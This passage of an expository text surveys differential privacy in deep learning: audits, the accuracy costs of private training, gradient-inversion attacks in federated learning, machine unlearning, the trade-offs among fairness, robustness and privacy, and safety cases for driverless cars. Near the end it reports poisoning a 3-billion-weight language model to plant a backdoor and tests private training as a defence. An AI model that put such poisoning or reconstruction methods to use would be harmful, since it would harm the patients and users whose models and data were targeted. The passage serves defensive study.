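These figures may be somewhat too high. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that many audits, like the 2024 study, tried several cutoffs for the attack and reported the best one without correcting for the choice. Valid methods gave estimates of the leak 5 to 93 per cent smaller.

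In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) modelled an attacker who knows only that the training data are a random half of some larger group. For one private method and certain groups, a stated ε of 7.5 gave people the same protection from this attacker as ε = 0.1 would, so the attacker could guess membership correctly at most 52.5 per cent of the time. The method was not DP-SGD. The advantage also shrank when the group contained outliers, so unusual patients, who are the most exposed, can rely on it least.

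A hospital also can't count on hiding the model's intermediate weights during training as an extra safeguard. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, 2024) showed that hiding them adds no privacy if an attacker can insert a specially designed gradient at every step.

### The cost in accuracy and computing

Google used a large amount of computation to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, at a strict privacy setting (ε ≤ 2). According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the company trained the model from scratch on 2,048 of its own AI chips. Each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of some 53 trillion tokens, or about four times through the training text.

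VaultGemma answered 11.2 per cent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Gemma 3, a model of the same size without this protection, scored 39.8 per cent, and the 2019 model GPT-2 scored 6.0 per cent. Google's researchers estimated the overall gap at about five years of progress. But when they gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, they detected no case where it continued with the original text or a near-copy. They did detect memorisation in every earlier Gemma model.

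Private training can also make a model produce more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained an older model on Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that could not have been in its earlier training data. They had it write those articles and used a program to check each claim against the originals. According to the program, 37.7 per cent of claims were supported after ordinary training, 33.8 per cent with ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε = 8. A model not trained on the articles scored 32.9 per cent, so the model trained with ε = 8 seems to have learned almost nothing from them. The program's verdicts often differed from those of human judges, but the judges also found the private model less accurate. If such a model drafted a patient's discharge summary, the summary might include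 an invented detail where the model should have left it out.

In medical imaging, how much performance is lost to privacy protection depends heavily on the amount of training data. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, trained networks on three datasets. In the table, 100 is a perfect score, and 0 is equivalent to guessing on the first two tasks and means no overlap with the correct outline on the others.

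| Task | Images | No protection | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying scans into 165 classes | 1.3 million | 71.8 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Finding skin lesions that need prompt treatment | 10,015 | 51.7 | 37.5 | 15.6 |
| Outlining the liver | 131 | 91.6 | 74.7 | 42.8 |
| Outlining liver tumours | 131 | 28.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Private training reduces accuracy more on small datasets because each batch is a larger share of the data, which raises the privacy loss μ unless the engineers add more noise. If the resulting network barely finds tumours, it protects the privacy of the patients in its training data but harms future patients whose tumours it misses.

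Computing a separate gradient for each record also takes time. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that DP-SGD took about 60 seconds for 200 training steps, compared with 30 for the paper's own private method, which does not clip individual gradients. On photographs of house numbers, the paper's method was 92.4 per cent accurate at ε = 3, while DP-SGD reached 86.8 per cent at ε = 8. An unprotected network reached 94.6 per cent.

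### Data that stay in the hospital or car

In federated learning, hospitals or cars train a shared network without handing over their images. A central server sends everyone the current weights. Each participant computes a gradient, or takes several training steps, on its own data and returns the result. The server averages the results, updates the weights and starts again.

The gradient can still contain the image. A neuron in the first layer computes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b from the pixels x₁ to xₙ. Raising b slightly raises this total by the same amount, while raising w₁ raises it by x₁ times as much. The gradient for w₁ is therefore x₁ times the gradient for b, and anyone who sees both can divide:

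x₁ = gradient for w₁ / gradient for b

If the two gradients are 0.1 and 0.2, dividing the first by the second gives the pixel's brightness, 0.5. Repeating the division for every pixel recovers the whole picture. With a batch of images, the division usually gives a mixture of all the images that activated the neuron.

Many image networks don't begin with a layer like this, but a dishonest server can insert one and set the batch size to one. Ziller and colleagues did this and recovered nearly every image from unprotected training, though a participant who checked the network's design would have noticed the added layer. With the real batch size of 3,328, they recovered fewer than 5 per cent of the images in the largest collection. An attacker can also search for a picture whose gradient matches the one she observed. According to *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), she can narrow the search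 to pictures that an image generator can produce.

Researchers disagree about how well such attacks work when the server follows the rules but inspects what it receives. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested the search method in this setting on image classifiers and object detectors. It judged reconstruction improbable in modern systems, even for a single image. But Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, solved for the images directly instead of searching. By passively observing one training round, they recovered 94 to 100 per cent of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images. The search method's failure therefore does not show that gradients are safe to share.

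Secure aggregation hides each participant's update from the server. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two hospitals have updates of 5 and 7 and share the secret number 100, they send 105 and −93. The server cannot read either update, but it can add the two numbers to get the correct total of 12.

The summed updates can reveal something about individual patients, and so can the finished network. In 2022 Dario Pasquini and colleagues showed that a dishonest server can also bypass the masking by sending different weights to different participants, so that everyone except the target returns an update of zero. Masking also makes it hard to detect an update that plants a backdoor, because the server cannot inspect updates individually. Ziller and colleagues recommend combining federated learning and secure aggregation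 with differential privacy, which limits what the sum reveals.

### How much noise is enough?

Ziller and colleagues found that very little noise was enough to stop their attack. With ε = 10⁹, they could not reconstruct any skin photographs or liver scans, and the networks were about as accurate as unprotected ones. They conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

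The advice is sensible, since this much noise barely affects performance, but it gives patients very little guaranteed protection. At ε = 10⁹ the formal limit on reconstruction is 100 per cent, so the only evidence of protection is that particular attacks failed. The attack Ziller and colleagues used divides one gradient by another, a calculation that even slight noise can spoil, and an attacker who expected noise might do better. *SPEAR++* (2025) reports a reconstruction attack that tolerates the noise of differential privacy. Ziller and colleagues warn against treating their result as permission to use any ε, and accept that such settings do not protect against membership inference.

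Most of the dispute concerns ε values between 1 and 10. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) contrasts theorists who want ε ≤ 1 with companies that often use values above 7. It adopts a scheme by Google researchers in which values up to 1 give strong protection, values up to 10 are a practical compromise, and higher values leave people highly vulnerable. Dwork and colleagues, who invented the measure, warn that a large ε can allow "a form of privacy theatre", according to *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025).

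Cyffers replies that any honest measure of privacy is hard to interpret, and that complaints about ε push organisations towards methods with no guarantee. The same ε can also mean different things. If the coin survey asked for a favourite emoji out of 3,790, it would need ε = 9.33 to return the true answer three quarters of the time. But the example is also evidence against a large ε, because the answer raises an observer's chance of guessing the emoji from one in 3,790 to three in four. That reveals far more than a "yes" in the original survey.

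*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that DP-SGD protects against an attacker who has the model's weights, while chatbot users see only its answers. This objection is a reason to accept a larger ε for a network that stays on a company's servers, but not for one that a carmaker installs in millions of cars.

Reporting μ, as Gomez and colleagues propose, would settle part of the argument. With Gaussian noise, an ε of 8 keeps every person's risk below 8 per cent in the table above, but the same ε sounds meaningless if nobody knows what noise produced it. Values of ε are comparable only when δ is the same, since ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private than ε = 6 with δ = 10⁻⁵. The US standards agency NIST published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) to help organisations judge privacy claims.

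### Making a network forget

Patients may withdraw their consent after a hospital has trained a network on their data. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, but deleting a record from a database does not undo its influence on the network's weights. Machine unlearning tries to remove that influence.

The exact way to remove a record's influence from a trained network is to retrain the network without that record. In 2019, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a version that needs less computation. Their method splits the data into parts, trains one network on each part and combines their predictions by vote. With 20 parts, deleting one record means retraining only one of the 20 networks. But deleting 20 random records would typically mean retraining about 13 of them. Each network also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which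 can make it worse at rare cases.

Approximate methods adjust the finished network instead. One raises the loss on the records to forget, then trains briefly on the others to repair the damage. The aim is a network that nobody could tell apart from a retrained one, and several methods have failed tests of this:

- In 2024 Jamie Hayes and colleagues adapted the likelihood-ratio attack to unlearning, with a separate comparison for each deleted record. They found that the simpler attacks in earlier papers had overstated the protection.
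- Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tried in 2024 to remove poisoned training examples from image classifiers and language models. The methods they tested did not remove the poison's effects, even with a generous amount of computing.
- Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues stored "unlearned" language models at lower numerical precision, a common way to save memory. Before this, the models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and afterwards 83 per cent.

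The last result suggests that these methods hid the knowledge more than they removed it. There is less to remove from a network trained with a small ε for each patient, because the network would have been nearly the same without that patient's data.

### One image, one patient or one family

Differential privacy protects one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. Ziller and colleagues calculated ε for each image because they did not know which images came from the same patient, although some patients in their largest collection contributed several. For a patient with k images, the bound weakens from e^ε to e^(kε), so ten images at ε = 1 leave her with ε = 10. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one passage of 1,024 tokens. A document could enter the training text up to seven times, with each copy counted separately, so the guarantee for a short document could be as weak as ε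 = 14.

Street footage is harder still to protect. At 30 frames a second, a pedestrian in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames, and the carmaker would have to know which ones show her to protect her as one person. A guarantee for one person's records also does not cover what those records reveal about relatives. A woman's genetic data, for example, reveal something about her brother even if he never gave a sample.

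Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee. A hospital that retrains its network every year at ε = 2, using the same patients, reaches ε = 20 after ten years by simple addition, or about 7.5 with Gaussian accounting and δ = 10⁻⁵. Regular retraining helps a network keep up with new scanners and new patients, so limiting it to protect privacy can make the network less safe. If several companies train on the same records, nobody may be tracking the total privacy loss. Releasing a network before and after deleting a record can also expose the person who requested the deletion. In 2024 Martin Bertran and colleagues showed that, for simple models, an attacker who compares the two versions can reconstruct the deleted record almost perfectly, even when the developer fully retrained the model without it.

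Many of the best results for private training depend on pretraining with public data, which the privacy guarantee does not cover. At ε = 8, Gomez and colleagues report accuracies of 81.4 per cent for a CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch and 96.7 per cent for one pretrained on ImageNet. Cyffers objects that the public and private images in such tests often overlap, which makes the task easier than it would be with truly private data. Public data can also be sensitive, since people may have posted a photograph for friends or had their details leaked. Google's researchers warn that calling a model private when only its final training was private can create a false sense of security. Ziller and colleagues used no pretraining, partly because the private medical datasets that might have helped could also leak.

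## Can one network be robust, fair and private at once?

Engineers usually pursue robustness, fairness and privacy with separate methods. Progress on one goal can undo progress on another because each method changes how much a single training record can affect the network. To protect privacy, DP-SGD limits this effect by clipping each record's gradient and adding noise. Fairness methods often increase the effect of records from people in small groups, and adversarial training can increase the effect of every record.

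### Private training hurts small groups most

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained networks on handwritten digits after reducing the number of 8s to 500, compared with about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary network was 97 per cent accurate on 8s and 99 per cent accurate on 2s. A network trained with DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 was still 98 per cent accurate on 2s, but only 77 per cent accurate on 8s.

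A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the network could learn them only if their gradients had a strong effect. Clipping or noise alone still left it 93 per cent accurate on 8s, so most of the damage came from combining the two. After 60 passes through the data, the average gradient for 8s still had a length of about 110, a sign that the network had much left to learn about them. With a clipping limit of 1, DP-SGD removed almost all of that length and then added noise about as large as what remained. Longer training did not close the gap, and larger batches narrowed it but raised ε.

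When the training data had 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, private training also reduced the accuracy of sex classification more for the darker-skinned people. Group size was not the only factor, though. In a set of wildlife photographs, reptiles were a fairly small class, but the private network still recognised them well.

The usual remedies for imbalance are hard to combine with DP-SGD. If engineers put ten copies of each rare image into the training data, one person's data can change the total gradient ten times as much, so the engineers need to add more noise to keep the same level of privacy.

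Private training can also make a model look fairer while making it useless. Suleymanov and colleagues compared private random forests with ordinary ones on records from a bank's marketing campaign. The private forests were 3 to 14 percentage points more accurate for customers with the common outcome, but 43 to 55 points less accurate for those with the rarer outcome, where their accuracy fell below 5 per cent. They seem to have given almost everyone the common label. If the rare outcome were a disease, such a model would miss nearly every patient in every group. Across the study's datasets, private training often reduced the measured gaps between groups, but largely because it made the models worse.

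### Can noise make a network fairer?

Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, argue that the effect depends on the data. They measure how easily a classifier could tell the two labels apart, say sick and healthy, within each group. If the measurements for each label follow a bell curve, and both curves in a group have the same spread, the score is

separability = (distance between the two averages)² / (8 × (variance + noise variance))

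A higher score means the best possible classifier makes fewer errors. The table applies the formula to two of their examples, with a noise variance of 1.

| | Group | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | A | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| | B | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Example 2 | A | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| | B | 11.5 | 0.68 |

In the first example, noise widens the gap between the groups from 1.3 to 3.9. Group B's measurements differ little between sick and healthy people, but they are very precise, and noise destroys that precision. In the second example, noise shrinks the gap from 11.1 to 0.3, and Nichani and colleagues count this as privacy helping fairness. But group A does not benefit. The gap closes because group B loses nearly all of its advantage, another case of levelling down.

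The theory also leaves out the clipping and the competition between groups that harmed the 8s. It adds noise to the input data instead of the gradients, so there is no clipping, and it gives each group its own classifier, so the groups do not compete for influence over shared weights. The theory shows that noise does not always widen a gap between groups, but it does not show that DP-SGD is harmless.

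According to Nichani and colleagues, Paul Mangold and colleagues proved in 2023 that the effect of private training on gaps between groups shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples, so hospitals with plenty of data should see a smaller effect. Pretraining on public images can also reduce the harm, since the network then has less to learn from the noisy gradients.

### Fairness can expose the people it is meant to help

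Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained decision trees, simple models that classify by a series of questions, on law students' records. They then required the trees to have equal miss and false-alarm rates across two racial groups. Without this requirement, the trees performed worst on a subgroup that made up 2.7 per cent of the data.

With the fairness rule, accuracy on this subgroup's training records rose from 43.4 to 54.3 per cent. On new records it rose only from 10.8 to 11.8 per cent, so the trees had mostly memorised these students instead of learning a pattern that applied to others like them. The students also lost privacy, because the accuracy of a membership-inference attack on the subgroup rose from 71.1 to 81.8 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

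The trade-off between fairness and privacy was less one-sided for a small neural network trained on artificial data. Accuracy on new records from the worst-served subgroup rose from 41.6 to 53.8 per cent, while the attack's accuracy rose from 60.7 to 68.3 per cent. Chang and Shokri also tried a method that changes only the trained network's outputs. It made the attack less accurate, but mainly by making the network less accurate for people it had served better. Accuracy for one such subgroup fell from 84.7 to 47.9 per cent. More training data reduced the privacy leak without this drawback.

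Suleymanov and colleagues tested five fairness methods on a wider range of data and found no general rule. The type of constraint Chang and Shokri used reduced the leak from random forests but did poorly on single trees and neural networks. Giving underrepresented people more weight often reduced their exposure slightly. Overall accuracy rarely changed by more than 3 percentage points, but accuracy for a single subgroup could change by 33 points.

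The smallest groups remained the most exposed under every method. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with a simplified calculation in which one person's effect on the predictions for her group is inversely proportional to the group's size. One person in a group of 50 has ten times as much effect as one in a group of 500, which makes her easier to detect. The same calculation suggests that collecting more records from small groups should help with both fairness and privacy, if people in those groups are willing to contribute them.

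### Adversarial training protects some classes better than others

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that adversarial training produces very uneven results across the classes of CIFAR-10, even though every class has the same number of training images. The perturbation budget was r = 8/255.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
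|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

The cat class lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness. Although these are classes of objects rather than groups of people, the disparity between classes matters for safety. A traffic-sign network could have good average robustness and still be easy to fool on one sign.

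Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with two classes, one more varied than the other. Suppose a single measurement averages −2 for the first class and 2 for the second, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The cutoff with the fewest errors overall is about −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8 per cent of the first class and 12.1 per cent of the second. An attacker who can shift the measurement by 1 in effect moves the averages to −1 and 1, and the best cutoff under attack is about 0.24. On unaltered inputs, this cutoff misclassifies 1.3 per cent of the first class and 18.9 per cent of the second, so preparing for the attack widens the gap between their error rates.

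They proved this for linear classifiers and normally distributed data, so the proof explains the direction of the effect in CIFAR-10 but not its size. Their remedy limits how far any class's clean or robust error may exceed the average. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a significant improvement from another method, which balances how often images of each class are mistaken for others and how often other images are mistaken for that class. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still describes the results of such methods as unsatisfactory.

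A network can be less robust for one group of people than for another even when it makes no errors on unaltered images. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that labels every example correctly but draws its boundary close to one subgroup. An attacker limited to altering each example by a fixed amount can fool the classifier on 70 per cent of that subgroup and 30 per cent of the other. With a different boundary, also perfectly accurate, the attacker can fool it on 30 per cent of each.

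Nobody can compute the exact distance to a deep network's decision boundary, so Nanda and colleagues used adversarial attacks to find an upper bound and randomised smoothing to find a lower bound for a smoothed version of the network. They tested two sets of face photographs and two of ordinary objects, and found less robust subgroups in almost every case. An audit of miss rates on clear photographs would not detect this difference in robustness, which could matter when the camera lens is dirty.

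### Robustness within a fairness limit

Adversarial training does not always widen gaps between groups. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained small models to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. An attacker could change each of six numbers, such as age and hours worked, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. In one version of adversarial training, they also limited the difference between the average probabilities the model gave to men and women.

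The table shows their results under attack for a network with one hidden layer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high and low earners. The selection gap is how much more often the network predicted a high income for men than for women. The last column gives the same gap among people who really had high incomes.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Selection gap | Gap among high earners |
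|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Adversarial with fairness limit | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

The limit halved the selection gap and lowered balanced accuracy by about 3 points, and the network remained much more robust than an ordinary one. But the limit also reversed the gap among high earners, so the network now missed a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women. Part of the change was levelling down, meaning that it came from worse results for men rather than better results for women. A stricter limit reduced the selection gap to 2.9 points and balanced accuracy to 67.0 per cent.

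The reversal follows from the conflict between fairness measures, since equal selection rates don't imply equal miss rates. An engineer who wants a robust detector with equal miss rates therefore has to include miss rates in the fairness constraint. The experiment had only three runs per method, and the figures for high earners varied by about 5 points between runs. It shows that a simple model can be somewhat robust and somewhat fair at once, but a camera network is a much harder test.

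### Robust networks can reveal more about their training data

Adversarial training uses only the training images, so it may make the network more stable around those images than around others. An attacker could use this difference to identify the training images. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network was 99 per cent accurate on its training images and 87 per cent on new ones, compared with 100 and 95 per cent for an ordinary network.

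Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured the leak from six defences, three of them designed to make robustness provable. Besides the usual attack, they tried one that first alters the image in question to mislead the network, then uses the network's response to decide whether it had trained on that image. They scored each attack by its advantage over guessing:

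advantage = 2 × (attack accuracy − 50%)

All six defences increased the privacy leak. Compared with undefended networks, the attacker's advantage was up to 4.5 times as large on photographs of faces, up to 3.5 times as large on CIFAR-10 and up to twice as large on pictures of clothing.

These are averages, and some people may be at much higher risk. The networks were also trained before researchers began adding millions of synthetic images to adversarial training. Those images may reduce the leak by making the network rely less on each original photograph, but the image generators were trained on the same photographs and could leak information about them too.

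### Does private training make a network easier to fool?

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) uses one theory to explain why DP-SGD both harms small groups and reduces robustness. It assumes that each image consists of two patches, one with a feature that reveals the class and one with only noise. Each class has a common feature and a rare one, and all the features are unrelated to one another. Training adjusts only the first of the network's two layers.

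The central quantity is the strength of a feature divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. Xu and Chen prove an upper limit on a group's loss, and the part of it due to privacy is proportional to

1 / (group's share of the data × clipping factor × feature-to-noise ratio)

The clipping factor is smaller for groups whose gradients DP-SGD shortens more. If one group has a quarter as many examples as another and a feature half as strong, and clipping affects both equally, this part of the limit is eight times as large for the smaller group. The formula agrees with the digit experiment and also predicts that a private network will misclassify more of the unusual members of a large class. When Xu and Chen trained a private network on handwritten digits, many of the digits it misread were poorly written.

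Privacy noise could weaken robustness by giving the network random weights for parts of the image unrelated to the label. An attacker can then change those parts to move the score, as she did with the linear pedestrian classifier. Xu and Chen's upper limit on the loss under attack rises with the amount of noise, but a higher limit does not prove that the loss itself is higher. Their proof also assumes that every feature is much stronger than the noise and that each batch contains a fixed share of the dataset.

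Their experiments on photographs do not settle the question. A private network with ε = 3 classified 58 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 3 per cent under attack with r = 4/255. The experiments include no ordinary network for comparison, and attackers can fool those almost every time too, so privacy may not be the cause. In a simulation built to match the theory, more noise made the network easier to fool on examples from some groups.

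The theory also implies a limit on how much public pretraining can help. Xu and Chen pretrained a network on upright CIFAR-10 images, then trained it privately on other images from the same collection. Its accuracy was 91 per cent when the private images were also upright, 66 per cent when they were rotated by 22.5 degrees and 43 per cent at 45 degrees. A hospital whose scans look nothing like public photographs should therefore expect less benefit from pretraining than the standard tests suggest.

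### Testing one defence against other risks

Most software for testing networks checks a defence only against the attack it was meant to stop. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a library that tests defences against eight risks, including adversarial examples, poisoned data, model stealing, membership inference and unequal treatment of groups. The library builds on earlier work by Duddu and colleagues, who identified overfitting and memorisation as the main reasons a defence against one risk affects another risk.

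Waheed and colleagues found in one test that privacy can improve security. They put a backdoor into a language model with three billion weights by poisoning some of the 67,349 sentences used to adapt it, then repeated the training with DP-SGD.

| Poisoned sentences | Backdoor success, no defence | With ε = 8 | With ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
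| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD limits the influence of each training sentence, so a few poisoned ones have little effect, but thousands that shift the model in the same direction still succeed. The formal guarantee does not explain the protection against 67 poisoned sentences, because for a group that large the bound grows from e^ε to e^(67ε), which is too large to be a useful limit. A better attack with the same number of sentences might therefore work. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean sentences, by up to 2 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 at ε = 1.

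In the library's tests, adversarial training did not consistently make a person's race or sex easier to infer from the network's outputs. It often helped an attacker build a copy that gave the same answers as the original, but some of the defended networks were not very robust, so a stronger defence might behave differently. None of these tests combined adversarial training, a fairness method and DP-SGD in one network.

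Methods for balancing several goals often rely on narrow definitions of them. Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, train a network to minimize a weighted sum of three losses, which penalize wrong predictions, unequal selection rates and revealing a sensitive trait such as sex. Hiding someone's sex does not hide whether her record was in the training data, and the method provides neither differential privacy nor resistance to adversarial examples. Ekanayake and colleagues also describe earlier methods that combine differential privacy with equal selection rates. These stayed reasonably accurate at moderate values of ε, but their accuracy fell steeply below ε = 2.

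### Which conflicts are unavoidable?

Some conflicts are mathematical. According to Nichani and colleagues, Rachel Cummings and colleagues proved in 2019 that no useful classifier can combine differential privacy with exact fairness. Their result concerns equal miss rates and the strict form of privacy, with δ = 0, and the reason is fairly simple:

1. If training can never produce a certain network from one dataset, its probability there is zero. The privacy definition then makes it zero for any dataset that differs by one record, because e^ε × 0 = 0.
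2. Changing one record at a time eventually turns any dataset into any other of the same size. Training must therefore be able to produce the same networks from all of them.
3. A network with exactly equal miss rates in one population will have unequal rates in some other population, unless it ignores its input. A private method that is always exactly fair can only produce networks that ignore their input.

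The contradiction disappears if a hospital accepts a small gap in miss rates between groups, and Cummings and colleagues gave a private method that achieves this approximate fairness. The impossibility matters little in practice, since nobody can measure miss rates exactly.

A more serious limit affects patients with very rare conditions. Suppose that without a certain patient's record, a network would have a 10 per cent chance of labelling a similar case correctly. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding her record can raise that chance to at most e × 10 per cent, or about 27 per cent. This limit applies to every training method that provides the same privacy guarantee. If the data contain two such patients, the limit rises to 74 per cent, and with three it is about 96 per cent. These are upper limits, and DP-SGD may need far more examples to come close to them.

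No comparable theorem implies that adversarial training must leave cats so much less protected than cars, or that robust networks must expose their training data as much as those Song and colleagues tested. These drawbacks come from particular methods and datasets, and larger datasets have already reduced some of them. For a rare disease, however, a hospital may need to pool its records with those of many others before a private network can learn to recognise the disease. Until then, the hospital has to choose between a weaker privacy guarantee for its current patients and more missed diagnoses among future ones.

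## How is a system containing a deep network judged safe enough?

Carmakers and hospitals cannot wait for a perfectly robust, fair and private network, so someone has to decide whether a system containing an imperfect one is safe enough to use. Engineers often decide this using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

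### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars on city streets at up to 30 miles an hour, but not in fog or snow. The hazard is that a car hits a pedestrian because the deep network that processes its camera images fails to detect the person in time. The company claims that under these conditions its cars will hit a pedestrian less than once per 10 million miles.

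Its engineers split the claim into parts they can measure. With made-up numbers, the argument could run as follows:

1. Recorded drives show that pedestrians step into a car's path about 1,000 times per million miles.
2. On test tracks and recorded footage, the camera network fails to find them in time in one case in 1,000.
3. A separate emergency brake, which uses a laser scanner, fails in one case in 100.

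crashes per million miles = 1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.01

That is one crash in 100 million miles, a tenth of the claimed rate. The calculation depends on several supporting claims, each with its own evidence and doubts.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The network copes with rain, glare and a dirty lens | Miss rates on altered images and on new footage from each city | Conditions nobody thought to test |
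| Printed patterns do not hide people | Attacks on the whole car, designed with full knowledge of it | A better attack may exist |
| No group faces a much higher risk | Miss rates by age, skin tone, posture and wheelchair use | Too few images of some groups |
| The laser brake works when the camera fails | Tests of both on the same difficult scenes | A cause that affects both |
| The cars run the software that the engineers tested | Version records and new tests after each update | Side effects of small changes |

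Companies can easily leave out the row on groups because the main claim is an average, which can be true even if the network misses children far more often than adults. A separate limit for each group would prevent this.

Privacy evidence rarely appears in a safety case because a leak of training footage does not cause a collision. Companies usually deal with leaks in a separate data-protection assessment. But privacy measures can affect the safety evidence. Training with DP-SGD may raise the miss rate for unusual pedestrians, and retraining after a deletion request produces a new network that the old tests do not cover.

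The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and this can bias the argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the team behind its safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway". An independent reviewer who looks for evidence against each claim can partly correct this bias.

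### Why testing alone is weak

The company could skip the argument and just drive until it had enough evidence, but this takes too long for rare failures. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, that chance has to be 5 per cent or less. This gives the same rule as for error-free random trials, with hours in place of trials:

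t = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Aviation authorities expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, which is 10,000 aircraft flying continuously for 34 years.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for cars in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles.

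These figures also hold only if neither the cars nor the roads change. A company that updates its software every few weeks is, strictly speaking, testing a new system each time. It can argue that most of the old evidence still applies, but it needs support for this, such as tests showing that the new version handles the old difficult scenes. Simulators can supply billions of miles cheaply, but only in scenes that somebody has programmed, and a network may detect simulated pedestrians more easily than real ones.

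### What engineers add around the network

Engineers can make the safety case easier by limiting where and when the system operates. For a self-driving car, they list the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which they have evidence, and call this list the operational design domain. The car then has to detect when it is about to leave the domain and respond correctly. In Waymo's flooded-road incident, the car detected the water but responded incorrectly by driving on.

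Redundant sensors help because they fail for different reasons. A printed pattern that fools a camera network does not change the distance that a laser scanner measures. But heavy fog weakens both. Suppose that whatever hides a pedestrian from the camera also hides her from the laser in one case in five. The crash rate in the example becomes

1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/5 = 0.2 per million miles

The car now hits a pedestrian once in 5 million miles, so the company's claim is false, even though each sensor can be as reliable as before. The mistake in the original calculation was to multiply two failure rates as if they were independent.

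John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that developing programs separately does not make their failures independent. They had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each one on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two networks trained on the same photographs probably share even more weaknesses, since adversarial examples that fool one network often fool another. Adding a different kind of sensor with a simple program is therefore likely to improve safety more than adding a second camera network.

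Engineers also add runtime monitors, programs that check the system while it operates. A monitor can use the signals of doubt described earlier or apply a physical rule. For example, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in 15 metres, so a monitor can brake whenever the laser detects an object closer than that plus a margin, whatever label the camera network gives it. In the general design, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, thoroughly verified one takes over before the system reaches a state it cannot recover from. The safety of this design depends on the monitor's sensor and a low rate of false alarms, not on a proof about the network.

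A car's simplest fallback is to stop, but even that can injure someone. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, name this crash and Uber's in Tempe as two that were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes.

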